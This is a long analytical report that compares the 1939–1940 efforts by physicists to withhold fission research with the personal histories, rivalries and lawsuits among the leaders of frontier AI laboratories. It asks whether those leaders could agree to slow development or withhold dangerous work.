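# Personal ties among the leaders of AI laboratories and whether they could agree to hold back

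## What the physicists of 1939 and 1940 tried to keep secret

Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their leaders have worked together, invested in one another's companies, lived in the same houses and sued one another. The question is whether these ties could support an agreement to slow development or withhold dangerous work. Withholding work means leaving a result unpublished, a model unreleased or a training run unstarted because of the harm it might do.

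In 1939 and 1940 a small group of physicists, mostly refugees from Europe and several of them friends, tried to stop the publication of research on uranium that pointed towards an atomic bomb. Their first attempt collapsed within weeks, but the second held through the war, though no law required either of them. Spencer Weart reconstructed the episode in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) from private papers and interviews while he was director of the Center for History of Physics at the American Institute of Physics. Several of the letters and cables survive.

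### Why the number of neutrons mattered

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei, and got results they could not at first interpret. Hahn turned to Lise Meitner, a former colleague whom Nazi policy had driven into exile. She and her nephew Otto Frisch explained in the journal *Nature* that the uranium nucleus had split into two lighter ones (Meitner and Frisch, *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, 1939). A second letter, Frisch's *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* (1939), compared this "fission" to a droplet dividing in two and put the energy released at about 200 million electron volts per nucleus. Burning one atom of carbon releases about four electron volts.

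Splitting a single nucleus releases far too little energy to heat a house or destroy a city. For that, each fission has to set off others. Neutrons can do this because they carry no charge and a nucleus does not repel them, but only if the splitting nucleus emits some neutrons of its own, called secondary neutrons. Physicists had good reason to expect these. Szilard and Zinn (1939) pointed out in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons* that the two fragments form with a large surplus of neutrons and probably in an excited state, so they might well emit some at once.

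If each fission releases an average of ν secondary neutrons, and a share p of them split another nucleus, then one fission leads to k = νp further fissions. The other neutrons escape through the surface of the material or are absorbed without causing fission. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1, with a single fission turning into kⁿ after n generations. At k = 2, about eighty generations are enough to use up a kilogram of uranium.

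The average number of neutrons released per fission, ν, determines how many neutrons a builder can lose and still sustain a chain reaction. If ν is one or less, no arrangement of materials will work. If it is two, at least half of the secondary neutrons must split another nucleus, which is hard to achieve. If it is 3.5, three in ten is enough. A physicist who read that fission released some neutrons learned that a chain reaction was conceivable, but needed to know how many to begin to judge whether anybody could make one. The quarrels of 1939 were largely about whether to publish that number.

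### The attempt of spring 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England in 1933 to escape the Nazi persecution of Jews, had been thinking about chain reactions for more than five years when the news of fission came. He had patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he had also written to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share results in the "dangerous zone" only among themselves. Each laboratory would hold back its results on the understanding that the others would do the same. The leading British physicists responded coolly. According to Weart, they thought his chain reaction unworkable (and were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind), suspected that he was after money, and found secrecy alien to science.

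By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, without a job, and Enrico Fermi, newly arrived from Italy, was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* give the only detailed account of their first exchange. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a Columbia colleague, to tell Fermi that the matter ought to stay secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When the two went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard later said that he and Fermi disagreed about what counted as caution, since Fermi thought it meant playing the possibility down and Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

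On 2 February Szilard, who had no post, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the head of a nuclear laboratory at the Collège de France in Paris. Besides Fermi, Joliot was the man most likely to look for secondary neutrons. Szilard recalled telling him that there should be no publication if fission turned out to emit neutrons, but the letter, which survives in the Joliot–Szilard correspondence (1937–1955), is much more tentative. Szilard wrote that a few physicists in New York were discussing whether to act, that they had reached no definite conclusions, and that he would send a cable if they did. He did warn of bombs that would be extremely dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". Two days later Fermi, who was in charge of the experiments, also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission and asked for help for another Italian refugee, but did not mention secrecy.

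Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium to make neutrons. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the secondary neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's group found them by a different method. Together the two groups estimated about two per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 15 March German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and the next day the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal.

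A few days later Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met in Washington to decide whether to publish the papers. Fermi held that publication was basic to scientific morality. The other two disagreed, and after a long discussion Fermi said that this was a democracy and he would abide by the majority's wish. He arranged for the journal to delay the papers indefinitely.

Then news came from Paris that Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had published a note in *Nature*, in the issue of 18 March, showing that fission releases neutrons. Szilard's letter had promised a cable, and Kowarski later explained that when weeks passed without one, they assumed the idea of withholding results had been abandoned. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because the French had not yet published how many neutrons fission releases. He argued that Columbia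 should stay silent whatever the French did, and that Joliot would have to agree to secrecy too, since the Americans would know his results and he would not know theirs. He was arguing for unilateral restraint, in which one laboratory withholds its results without a promise from any other, to press the others to join. Fermi was not persuaded. They passed the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, who took some time over it.

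Szilard's friends used the delay to seek an agreement. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré who had become close friends with Halban years before, cabled him a specific proposal on 31 March. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, and the journals would hold them until it was certain that publishing them would do no harm. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Weisskopf also cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, and Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian at Princeton, wrote to Paul Dirac in Cambridge to ask him to support Blackett. Wigner stressed that the matter was urgent because American scientists were willing to hold back their papers but knew they stood to lose if others published and they did not. Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly promised support.

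Niels Bohr, then visiting the United States from Copenhagen, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and doubted even more that anyone could keep it from military experts. He agreed anyway and drafted a letter asking his institute to withhold its results, though he seems not to have mailed it at once. Merle Tuve's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which had also detected some neutrons, promised to withhold future papers. Maurice Goldhaber at Illinois also agreed, as did John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly every important American physics paper. Only the French had not yet answered.

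Joliot, Halban and Kowarski refused. Around 5 April they cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had reported in February on the work of Richard Roberts, a member of Tuve's group. Szilard replied that Roberts had found only delayed neutrons, which come out seconds after fission and are harmless, and that Tuve's group had agreed to cooperate. He asked again, and Joliot answered briefly that he had studied the question and thought it best to publish.

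Accounts differ on why Joliot refused. Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American history, put it down to a single letter in the *Physical Review*, sent in before all the Americans had joined. Joliot wrote to Szilard on 19 April that his only reasons were that other people were working on the question and that the press, in France and abroad, was already explaining the energy that fission might yield. He agreed with the principle of a pact but said that, to be effective, it would have to cover every laboratory likely to take up the subject. His colleagues later recalled other reasons. Joliot believed in the open fellowship of scientists. If the group held back, others might overtake it, and it might then struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which the French thought a much nearer prospect than a bomb. They could hardly believe that everyone would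 keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia department. And copies passed around four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Weart drew this longer list from later testimony, so each point in it is less secure than the letter. But people rarely mention a fear of losing priority and funds when they write to a rival, so the absence of that fear from Joliot's letter proves little.

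Pegram decided that Columbia should publish, partly because of a mistake, according to Szilard. Rabi had visited Illinois, found that Goldhaber knew the Columbia results, and concluded that they had leaked. In fact Szilard had sent them to Goldhaber, who had promised to keep them secret. The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April. On 22 April *Nature* printed the second French paper, which put the number of neutrons per fission between three and four.

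That estimate was too high; the true value is about 2.5. In a *Memorandum* (1939) written the day after the French paper came out, Szilard still thought it almost certain that the number was about two. But the French figure was the one in print, and it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction in uranium was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, unaware of his letter, wrote to the War Office. Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists approached the Soviet Academy of Sciences at about the same time, though Weart says only that the French work may have prompted them.

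Weart concludes that the effort failed disastrously "after coming within an inch of success". The scheme did come close to universal assent among the laboratories Szilard had approached. The case for calling its failure disastrous is weaker, because secrecy would at most have delayed the Germans. Fission was a German discovery, and *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) found that the prospect of an immensely destructive bomb was common knowledge in 1939, even if few people thought hard about it. A German laboratory with a strong neutron source could eventually have counted the neutrons released in fission itself.

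### What worked in 1940

Szilard did not consider the matter closed. In July 1939 he told Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that it might be possible later to halt certain kinds of publication as "a sort of second line of defense". He turned out to be right. After the war began in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but papers kept appearing in the United States, which was still neutral.

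The American government had by now set up a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, but it left secrecy to the physicists. At the committee's meeting in April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, an observer, suggested that the physicists impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary. A few had already begun. In February Szilard had finished a paper with detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor, which he sent to the *Physical Review* with a request not to print it until further notice. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

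The most consequential of these early cases concerned carbon. A reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a light material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so that they split enough nuclei. Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite a suitable moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but he agreed after Pegram, who had ruled for publication a year earlier, also asked him to keep it secret. German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can know that, but the case does show that withholding a single measurement could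 matter a great deal when a competitor had got it wrong.

In late May, Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a manuscript on getting atomic energy from uranium-238, the common form of the metal, which does not itself sustain a chain reaction. Turner reasoned that uranium-238 in a reactor would absorb neutrons and turn by steps into a new element, which he predicted would be fissionable. That element was later named plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied at once that his own paper was secret, implying that some official action was under way, though there was hardly any. Turner then asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper.

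Nobody had thought to approach Berkeley about this line of work. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had bombarded uranium and observed neptunium, the first step on Turner's route. They had not connected their research on new elements with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped to settle the argument over secrecy.

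Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had known Szilard and Wigner for years and had discussed the problem with them. That spring he had already proposed a committee to control publication to the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The council set one up to cover every field of military interest, with a subcommittee on uranium under Breit, and he began writing to journal editors on his own initiative. An editor who received a paper that might be sensitive sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it among his subcommittee and told the editor whether to print it. Papers they judged sensitive went only to a limited circle of researchers. According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, the committee had secured the cooperation of 237 journals within a year.

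The interview *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975) shows how improvised the arrangement was. Breit avoided the word uranium and described his subcommittee as dealing with isotopes. He wrote to Fermi, Wigner and others without waiting for anyone to clear them officially, and had trouble over Hans Bethe, whose reliability somebody in a high position doubted. He left Szilard off because of a prejudice against him. Smyth judged the arrangement very successful in preventing publication and congratulated the country's scientists on a purely voluntary effort. He also attributed its success to the fact that most physicists soon went into war work, which left the committee with almost no papers to judge.

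The extent of the silence was itself a clue that research was being kept secret. A wartime issue of TIME reported the voluntary censorship and noted that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice, for lack of new research that was not secret. In the Soviet Union, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and no American response followed. Igor Golovin, who worked with Kurchatov, later said the missing response was one of the things that convinced the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. His remark comes through a book by the physicist Herbert York and then through Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, so it is weak evidence for what Flerov himself thought. But any attentive reader of the journals could easily have drawn the same conclusion.

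### What an agreement of this kind needed

The two attempts turned out differently in large part because of the number of parties. In 1939 the plan needed laboratories in four countries, and one refusal was enough to end it. To meet Joliot's stricter test, a pact would have had to cover every laboratory able to work on fission, including German ones, even though the whole purpose was to keep results from the Germans. Fermi and the French also both believed that scientists everywhere were racing to detect secondary neutrons, when only Columbia and Paris were doing such experiments. If either had known this, the two laboratories could have kept that result between them. By the summer of 1940 the war had silenced the French, British and German journals, and Breit had only Americans to persuade.

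Each party stood to lose mostly credit, and both schemes tried to make that loss temporary. Under Weisskopf's plan, the journals would have received papers in the usual way, which would have certified who discovered what and when. Breit promised eventual publication with the original date and a note on the authors' public spirit. Szilard wanted a fund for younger physicists who had not yet made a name, because he thought nobody should ask them for such a sacrifice without compensation. Breit's promise was kept. In 1941 Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues at Berkeley submitted the papers announcing plutonium. These appeared in April 1946, and *Out in the open* (Ball, 2004) reports that they carried a footnote stating that the authors had voluntarily withheld them. They were among 18 papers and letters on a list that Tate drew up that spring (APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium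 Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces parts of his correspondence). Seaborg and McMillan later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Neither scheme offered the French anything for the funds they feared losing.

A breach of secrecy was easy to see because it was a journal article, though by then the information was out. Work that stayed in the laboratory was hidden from outsiders, but nobody had asked for any limit on it. Fermi and Szilard ran further experiments together in the spring of 1939. By Szilard's account, American experiments aimed at a chain reaction then lapsed from that summer until the following spring, but no agreement had stopped them, and he had been asking the Navy for money to speed them up. Government spending on uranium research grew as the censorship took hold. The episode is therefore a much closer precedent for withholding results than for slowing development. An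 agreement to slow development would have to detect breaches inside laboratories, which the physicists never needed to do.

There was almost no way to enforce secrecy in 1939. Pegram could decide for Columbia and Joliot for Paris, but others had to be persuaded. Breit had no legal power either. As late as 1946 Richard Tolman, who had chaired the Manhattan Project's committee on declassification, told Tate that an article belonged to its author and that neither author nor editor was legally obliged to consult anyone before publishing, though he thought it prudent to do so and warned of the Espionage Act. But Breit had the help of the editors, through whom any paper had to pass, and the war had changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the cyclotron laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

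Friendship helped less than one might expect in both 1939 and 1940. Because Weisskopf knew Halban, the 1939 proposal for secrecy reached Paris quickly, but the French rejected it within days. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American, so standing counted for more than friendship. In 1940 Szilard and Wigner passed the idea to Breit, whom they knew, but the arrangement depended on Breit's seat in the National Research Council. Szilard, who had argued for secrecy longest, had no place in the arrangement.

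Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has likened himself to Szilard, according to *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios summary of *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), Kevin Roose's book about the leaders of the AI laboratories. VandeHei describes Szilard as Amodei's hero and reports that Amodei used to give every new employee Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. He sees the likeness in Szilard's decision that, once the blueprint was known, America had to build or control the weapon or lose to Nazi Germany.

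Szilard also turned to the government. In July 1939, three months after the French refusal, he and Wigner visited Albert Einstein on Long Island. Szilard then drafted the letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed on 2 August. The text held by the Nuclear Museum cites the work of Joliot, Fermi and Szilard as evidence that a chain reaction was coming, and Szilard had tried to keep some of that work out of print that spring. He still sought secrecy after the letter. Six months after Einstein signed it, Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold his reactor paper. He became chief physicist at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory in 1942, and the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) covers what he did after that.

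## How the leaders of the AI laboratories know one another, and where they fell out

Many leaders of today's frontier laboratories once worked at OpenAI, including founders of Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They have closer ties than Szilard had with Joliot, whom he could reach only by letter and cable.

How these people met is mostly undisputed, but how they fell out is harder to establish. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put sworn testimony and hundreds of pages of emails, text messages and diaries on the public record. No court has examined the quarrels that led to Anthropic's founding. The detailed accounts of those quarrels come from journalists who interviewed current and former employees, most of them unnamed. Some of these employees probably own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

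### DeepMind, and the laboratory founded to rival it

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in September 2010. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy with a doctorate in neuroscience, had met Legg at University College London, and Suleyman was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother. Their early backers included Peter Thiel's venture capital firm Founders Fund, the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, who had helped build Skype, and Musk, who ran SpaceX and Tesla.

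A conversation with Hassabis in the SpaceX cafeteria led Musk to invest in DeepMind, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga*, a trade-press timeline. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund had put them in touch, and Hassabis visited in 2012 or 2013. Musk described a Mars colony as a refuge in case war or an asteroid ruined the Earth. Hassabis replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could follow people to Mars and destroy the colony too. Musk said nothing for a full minute, and afterwards invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep watch on the technology.

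When Google moved to buy DeepMind in late 2013, Musk and Nosek tried to assemble a rival bid. They called Hassabis from a party in Los Angeles and talked for an hour. Musk told him that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, should not control the future of AI. Hassabis still sold to Google in January 2014, for about $500 million. Page agreed to set up a safety council with Musk as a member. It met once, at SpaceX, with Page, Hassabis, the Google chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman present, and Musk concluded that it was worthless. The right people attended, and they all knew one another, but nothing obliged them to meet again.

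Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, shared the worry about Google. In a May 2015 email, now part of the record in Musk's lawsuit, he told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". That summer Musk dined at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park, California, with Greg Brockman, an early employee of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher at Google. Wired reported in 2016 that Altman had arranged the dinner. Musk later testified that a quarrel with Page also pushed him towards a new laboratory. Page had called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds.

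OpenAI opened on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit with eleven co-founders and with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Its backers pledged $1 billion, of which Musk eventually gave about $38 million. Musk personally recruited Sutskever and called him the linchpin of the project. Sutskever had been a student of Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, where in 2012 they and Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, the image-recognition program that persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks. Google hired all three in 2013. Dario Amodei trained as a physicist, took a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton and did postdoctoral research at Stanford before he too joined Google, in its AI research group Google Brain, according to Expansión's *La paradoja de Dario Amodei* (2026).

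OpenAI's founders recruited from Google and agreed above all that Google should not be first. That was enough to bring them together, but it did not settle which of them should be in charge.

### Musk's exit

In 2017, Musk wanted a majority of the equity in a for-profit version of OpenAI and the right to choose most of its board. Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk had said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars and that controlling OpenAI could help him raise it. Brockman said that when the talks over control collapsed, Musk stormed round the table so aggressively that Brockman thought Musk would hit him, then tore a painting off the wall and threatened to withhold his money. According to Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026), Altman testified to another tense exchange, in which Musk suggested that control could pass to his children when he died.

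Both witnesses gave this evidence under oath, but they were defendants whom Musk was trying to remove from their jobs. Musk says he withdrew his support because the others had deceived him about their intentions. But documents show that while he still sat on OpenAI's board, he secretly recruited one of its co-founders, Andrej Karpathy, to run a team at Tesla, and wrote to a Tesla executive that the people at OpenAI would want to kill him for it. He left the board in February 2018, citing a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work.

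Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's companies, a former OpenAI board member and the mother of four of his children, testified at the trial. The evidence included details of how she kept Musk informed about OpenAI after he left, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

### The house on Delano Avenue and the founding of Anthropic

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal wrote the fullest account of the split between Altman and Amodei. Their article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, draws on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. It begins in 2016 in a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco. Amodei lived there with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who had founded a philanthropy in the effective altruism movement, one of the first communities to take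 the dangers of AI seriously. Brockman knew Daniela from Stripe, where she worked, and often visited.

One day early that year, Brockman, Amodei and Karnofsky argued about what to tell the public. Brockman thought that if AI was going to change everybody's life, its makers had to tell all Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Amodei said it would be better to tell the government first. Brockman came away believing the other two did not want the public to know. Fermi and Szilard had a similar disagreement about withholding information, but in this case nobody had a result to withhold.

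Amodei joined OpenAI a few months later, having turned down an invitation to its founding team. In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing each employee's contribution, and OpenAI then dismissed between 10 and 20 per cent of its 60 staff. Amodei thought this needlessly cruel.

That autumn Amodei hired an adviser on ethics and policy, who proposed to OpenAI's leaders in a presentation that the laboratory act as a coordinator among AI companies, and eventually between them and the American government. In Hagey and Jin's account, Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei regarded selling it to Russia and China as close to treason and considered resigning.

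Kevin Roose tells the story somewhat differently in an article for The Atlantic, drawn from the book in which Amodei likens himself to Szilard. According to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), a Chinese summary of that article, five people who knew of the plan told Roose that it was code-named "Countries". It began as an international alliance to develop the technology jointly, share the proceeds and manage the risks, but became a scheme in which governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, would pay for a chance of early access. Amodei warned in an internal email that this could intensify competition among countries, and that OpenAI could hardly claim to serve humanity while selling access. OpenAI dropped the plan.

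The two accounts disagree on how the plan started, and both rely on unnamed insiders, though Roose also obtained internal emails and chat records. They agree that a proposal for coordination among laboratories became a fundraising scheme within the company that was supposed to coordinate them, and that the person who had sponsored it nearly left.

After Musk's exit, Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge, and Altman agreed. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if they thought he was doing badly. Amodei thought this conflicted with the promise Altman had made to him.

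Several quarrels followed over who got credit and who could work on what. Brockman wanted to join the work on language models, which the researcher Alec Radford had begun and Daniela Amodei, by then also at OpenAI, was helping to lead. She offered to step down rather than have him on the project. In November 2019 Altman made Dario Amodei vice president of research and told the board by email that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever and had agreed not to disparage projects he did not believe in. A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him. They denied it and called in the executive whom Altman had named as his source. When she said she knew nothing about it, Altman denied having made the claim, and the siblings shouted at him. The account does not include Altman's side of that scene.

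Late in 2020 a group formed around Amodei to start a new company. Altman went to Amodei's house and asked him to stay at OpenAI. Amodei replied that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. In a long memo he described two kinds of AI company. Market companies hoped to improve the world by selling products, and he counted OpenAI as one of these. Public good companies did safety research and dealt with the dangers of AI. He thought the ideal was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

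Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues announced their resignation from OpenAI at a staff meeting in December 2020. Jack Clark, one of the seven, had just typed in the chat that he loved them all when the company removed the seven from the call, closed their email and locked their laptops, according to 量子位's summary. The seven had already used a private Slack channel to plan which researchers to take, where to raise money and how much computing power they would need. They called the negotiations "The Divorce". The two sides discussed how many employees and what research material the seven could take, how long each side would refrain from poaching the other's staff and whether either could criticise the other in public, but none of these topics concerned how fast either company would build more powerful systems.

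The founders say they left over principle. In a conversation published by Stanford's business school in June 2026, Daniela Amodei said the seven shared a concern about the effects of what they were building and wanted to pursue their own view of safety, Expansión reports. Dario Amodei has said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that he did not object to selling products. Hagey and Jin's sources also cite competition for power and credit. Both explanations can be true, and the memo is good evidence that the disagreement over purpose was real at the time. But the quarrels over Brockman were about personal trust, and a disagreement over safety policy alone would not explain why Amodei refused to work with him.

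People close to Anthropic say the distrust has lasted. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, reports that Amodei has long feared that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI systems. Some Anthropic staff joke that he has a derangement syndrome about Altman. The profile's sources are investors, employees and former employees, most of them unnamed.

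### The crisis of November 2023

Sutskever stayed at OpenAI after the split, but he too came to distrust Altman. He told three board members that he did not think Altman should have his finger on the button for artificial general intelligence, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, a digest of an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. He also drew on about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents to compile memos alleging that Altman had misrepresented safety procedures to the board. The newsletter GenAI Works describes these memos in a summary of a New Yorker investigation, which also drew on private notes that Amodei had kept for years. The memos date from the time, but they contain allegations from only one side.

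OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. According to R&D World, 738 of the company's 770 employees threatened to resign. Sutskever signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and Altman came back within days.

A Reuters feature of June 2026, carried by Daily Sabah, reports that before Altman returned, the directors spoke briefly to Amodei about merging OpenAI and Anthropic under his leadership. A former OpenAI executive said in a deposition that the board considered the idea "extremely briefly" before turning to others. R&D World reports that Amodei declined both the merger and Altman's job. The deposition makes it fairly certain that the board considered a merger, but gives no reason to think one came close. Even so, three people told Reuters that news of the talks infuriated many OpenAI employees, and that their anger persisted after Altman's return.

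The approach also shows how close the companies still were. When OpenAI's directors needed a new leader in an emergency, they turned to the man who had left in protest three years earlier. If they had succeeded, two of the leading laboratories would have had the same chief executive, and some of the coordination discussed in this report would have become an internal matter. OpenAI's staff made the attempt hopeless by siding with Altman.

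Sutskever left in mid-2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, went to Anthropic the same year and complained publicly that safety at OpenAI had given way to "shiny products". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who did much of the work behind ChatGPT, joined Anthropic in August 2024. Six months later he left for Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Another co-founder, Durk Kingma, went from OpenAI to Google Brain and then to Anthropic. By May 2026 only three of the eleven co-founders still had active roles at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba.

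Movement on this scale means researchers at each laboratory have former colleagues at several of the others. They probably know a lot about how the others work, including things their leaders would never tell each other. This movement has also led to lawsuits. Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of inducing an xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to steal trade secrets, but a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI did so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

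### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023 and staffed it with engineers from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. Also that March, he signed an open letter asking developers to stop work for six months on anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla later said he was 80 per cent inclined to think Musk had called for a slowdown so that he could catch up, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Khosla had invested in OpenAI and was not a neutral judge, but anyone who proposes a slowdown while building a competitor can expect the same suspicion.

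Musk first sued OpenAI in early 2024, withdrew the suit in June and filed a new one in August. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and turned the charity into a business. He asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove both men and undo the company's restructuring. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk was trying to sabotage a competitor.

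The trial opened in Oakland on 28 April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors found, after less than two hours, that Musk had waited too long to sue. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyers announced an appeal, according to AP's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI* (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits, so the verdict leaves open whether Altman deceived Musk, and whether Musk sued on principle or to damage a rival.

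The public learned more from the evidence than from the verdict. The evidence included Brockman's personal diaries, and texts in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, discussed buying OpenAI together. Asked under oath to rank the AI companies, Musk put Anthropic first, OpenAI second, Google third and his own further down. He also admitted that xAI had trained its Grok model partly on the output of OpenAI's models.

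Semafor called the case a family squabble within a new aristocracy. The description fits how few people were involved and how long they had known one another, but it makes the case sound too mild, since Musk had asked a court to take the company away from the people running it.

### The open feud of 2026

Altman and Amodei kept their dislike mostly private until early 2026. In February Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads that mocked OpenAI, without naming it, for deciding to put ads in its chatbot. Altman wrote on X that the campaign was funny but "clearly dishonest" (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, at an AI summit in New Delhi, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked the technology leaders on stage to join hands and raise them. Altman and Amodei, standing side by side, would not take each other's hand and awkwardly touched elbows instead. A video of the moment spread widely.

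The dispute with the Pentagon was more serious. Anthropic had refused the terms of a Defense Department deal because it wanted limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said he was declaring the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced its own agreement to do classified work. Amodei then sent his staff a Slack message, which leaked. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) quotes him calling OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater" and describing many of Altman's comments as lies. He saw the episode as part of a pattern he had often observed in Altman. Anthropic sued the government over its exclusion.

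Amodei wrote the message himself and did not mean it for the public, so it is better evidence of what he thinks than the accounts of unnamed colleagues. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI did, because he was writing in anger after losing the bid. Colleagues told Hagey and Jin that he had made harsher remarks, such as comparing the fight between Altman and Musk to the one between Hitler and Stalin, but those accounts are second-hand.

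OpenAI and Anthropic also competed that year as both prepared to sell shares to the public. Three people told Reuters that executives at each company had pressed their banks for information about the other's plans, and some banks put up internal barriers between the teams advising the two companies. The executives' attempts to get this information through banks suggest that the former colleagues did not trust each other. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each, while OpenAI ruled out a listing in 2026.

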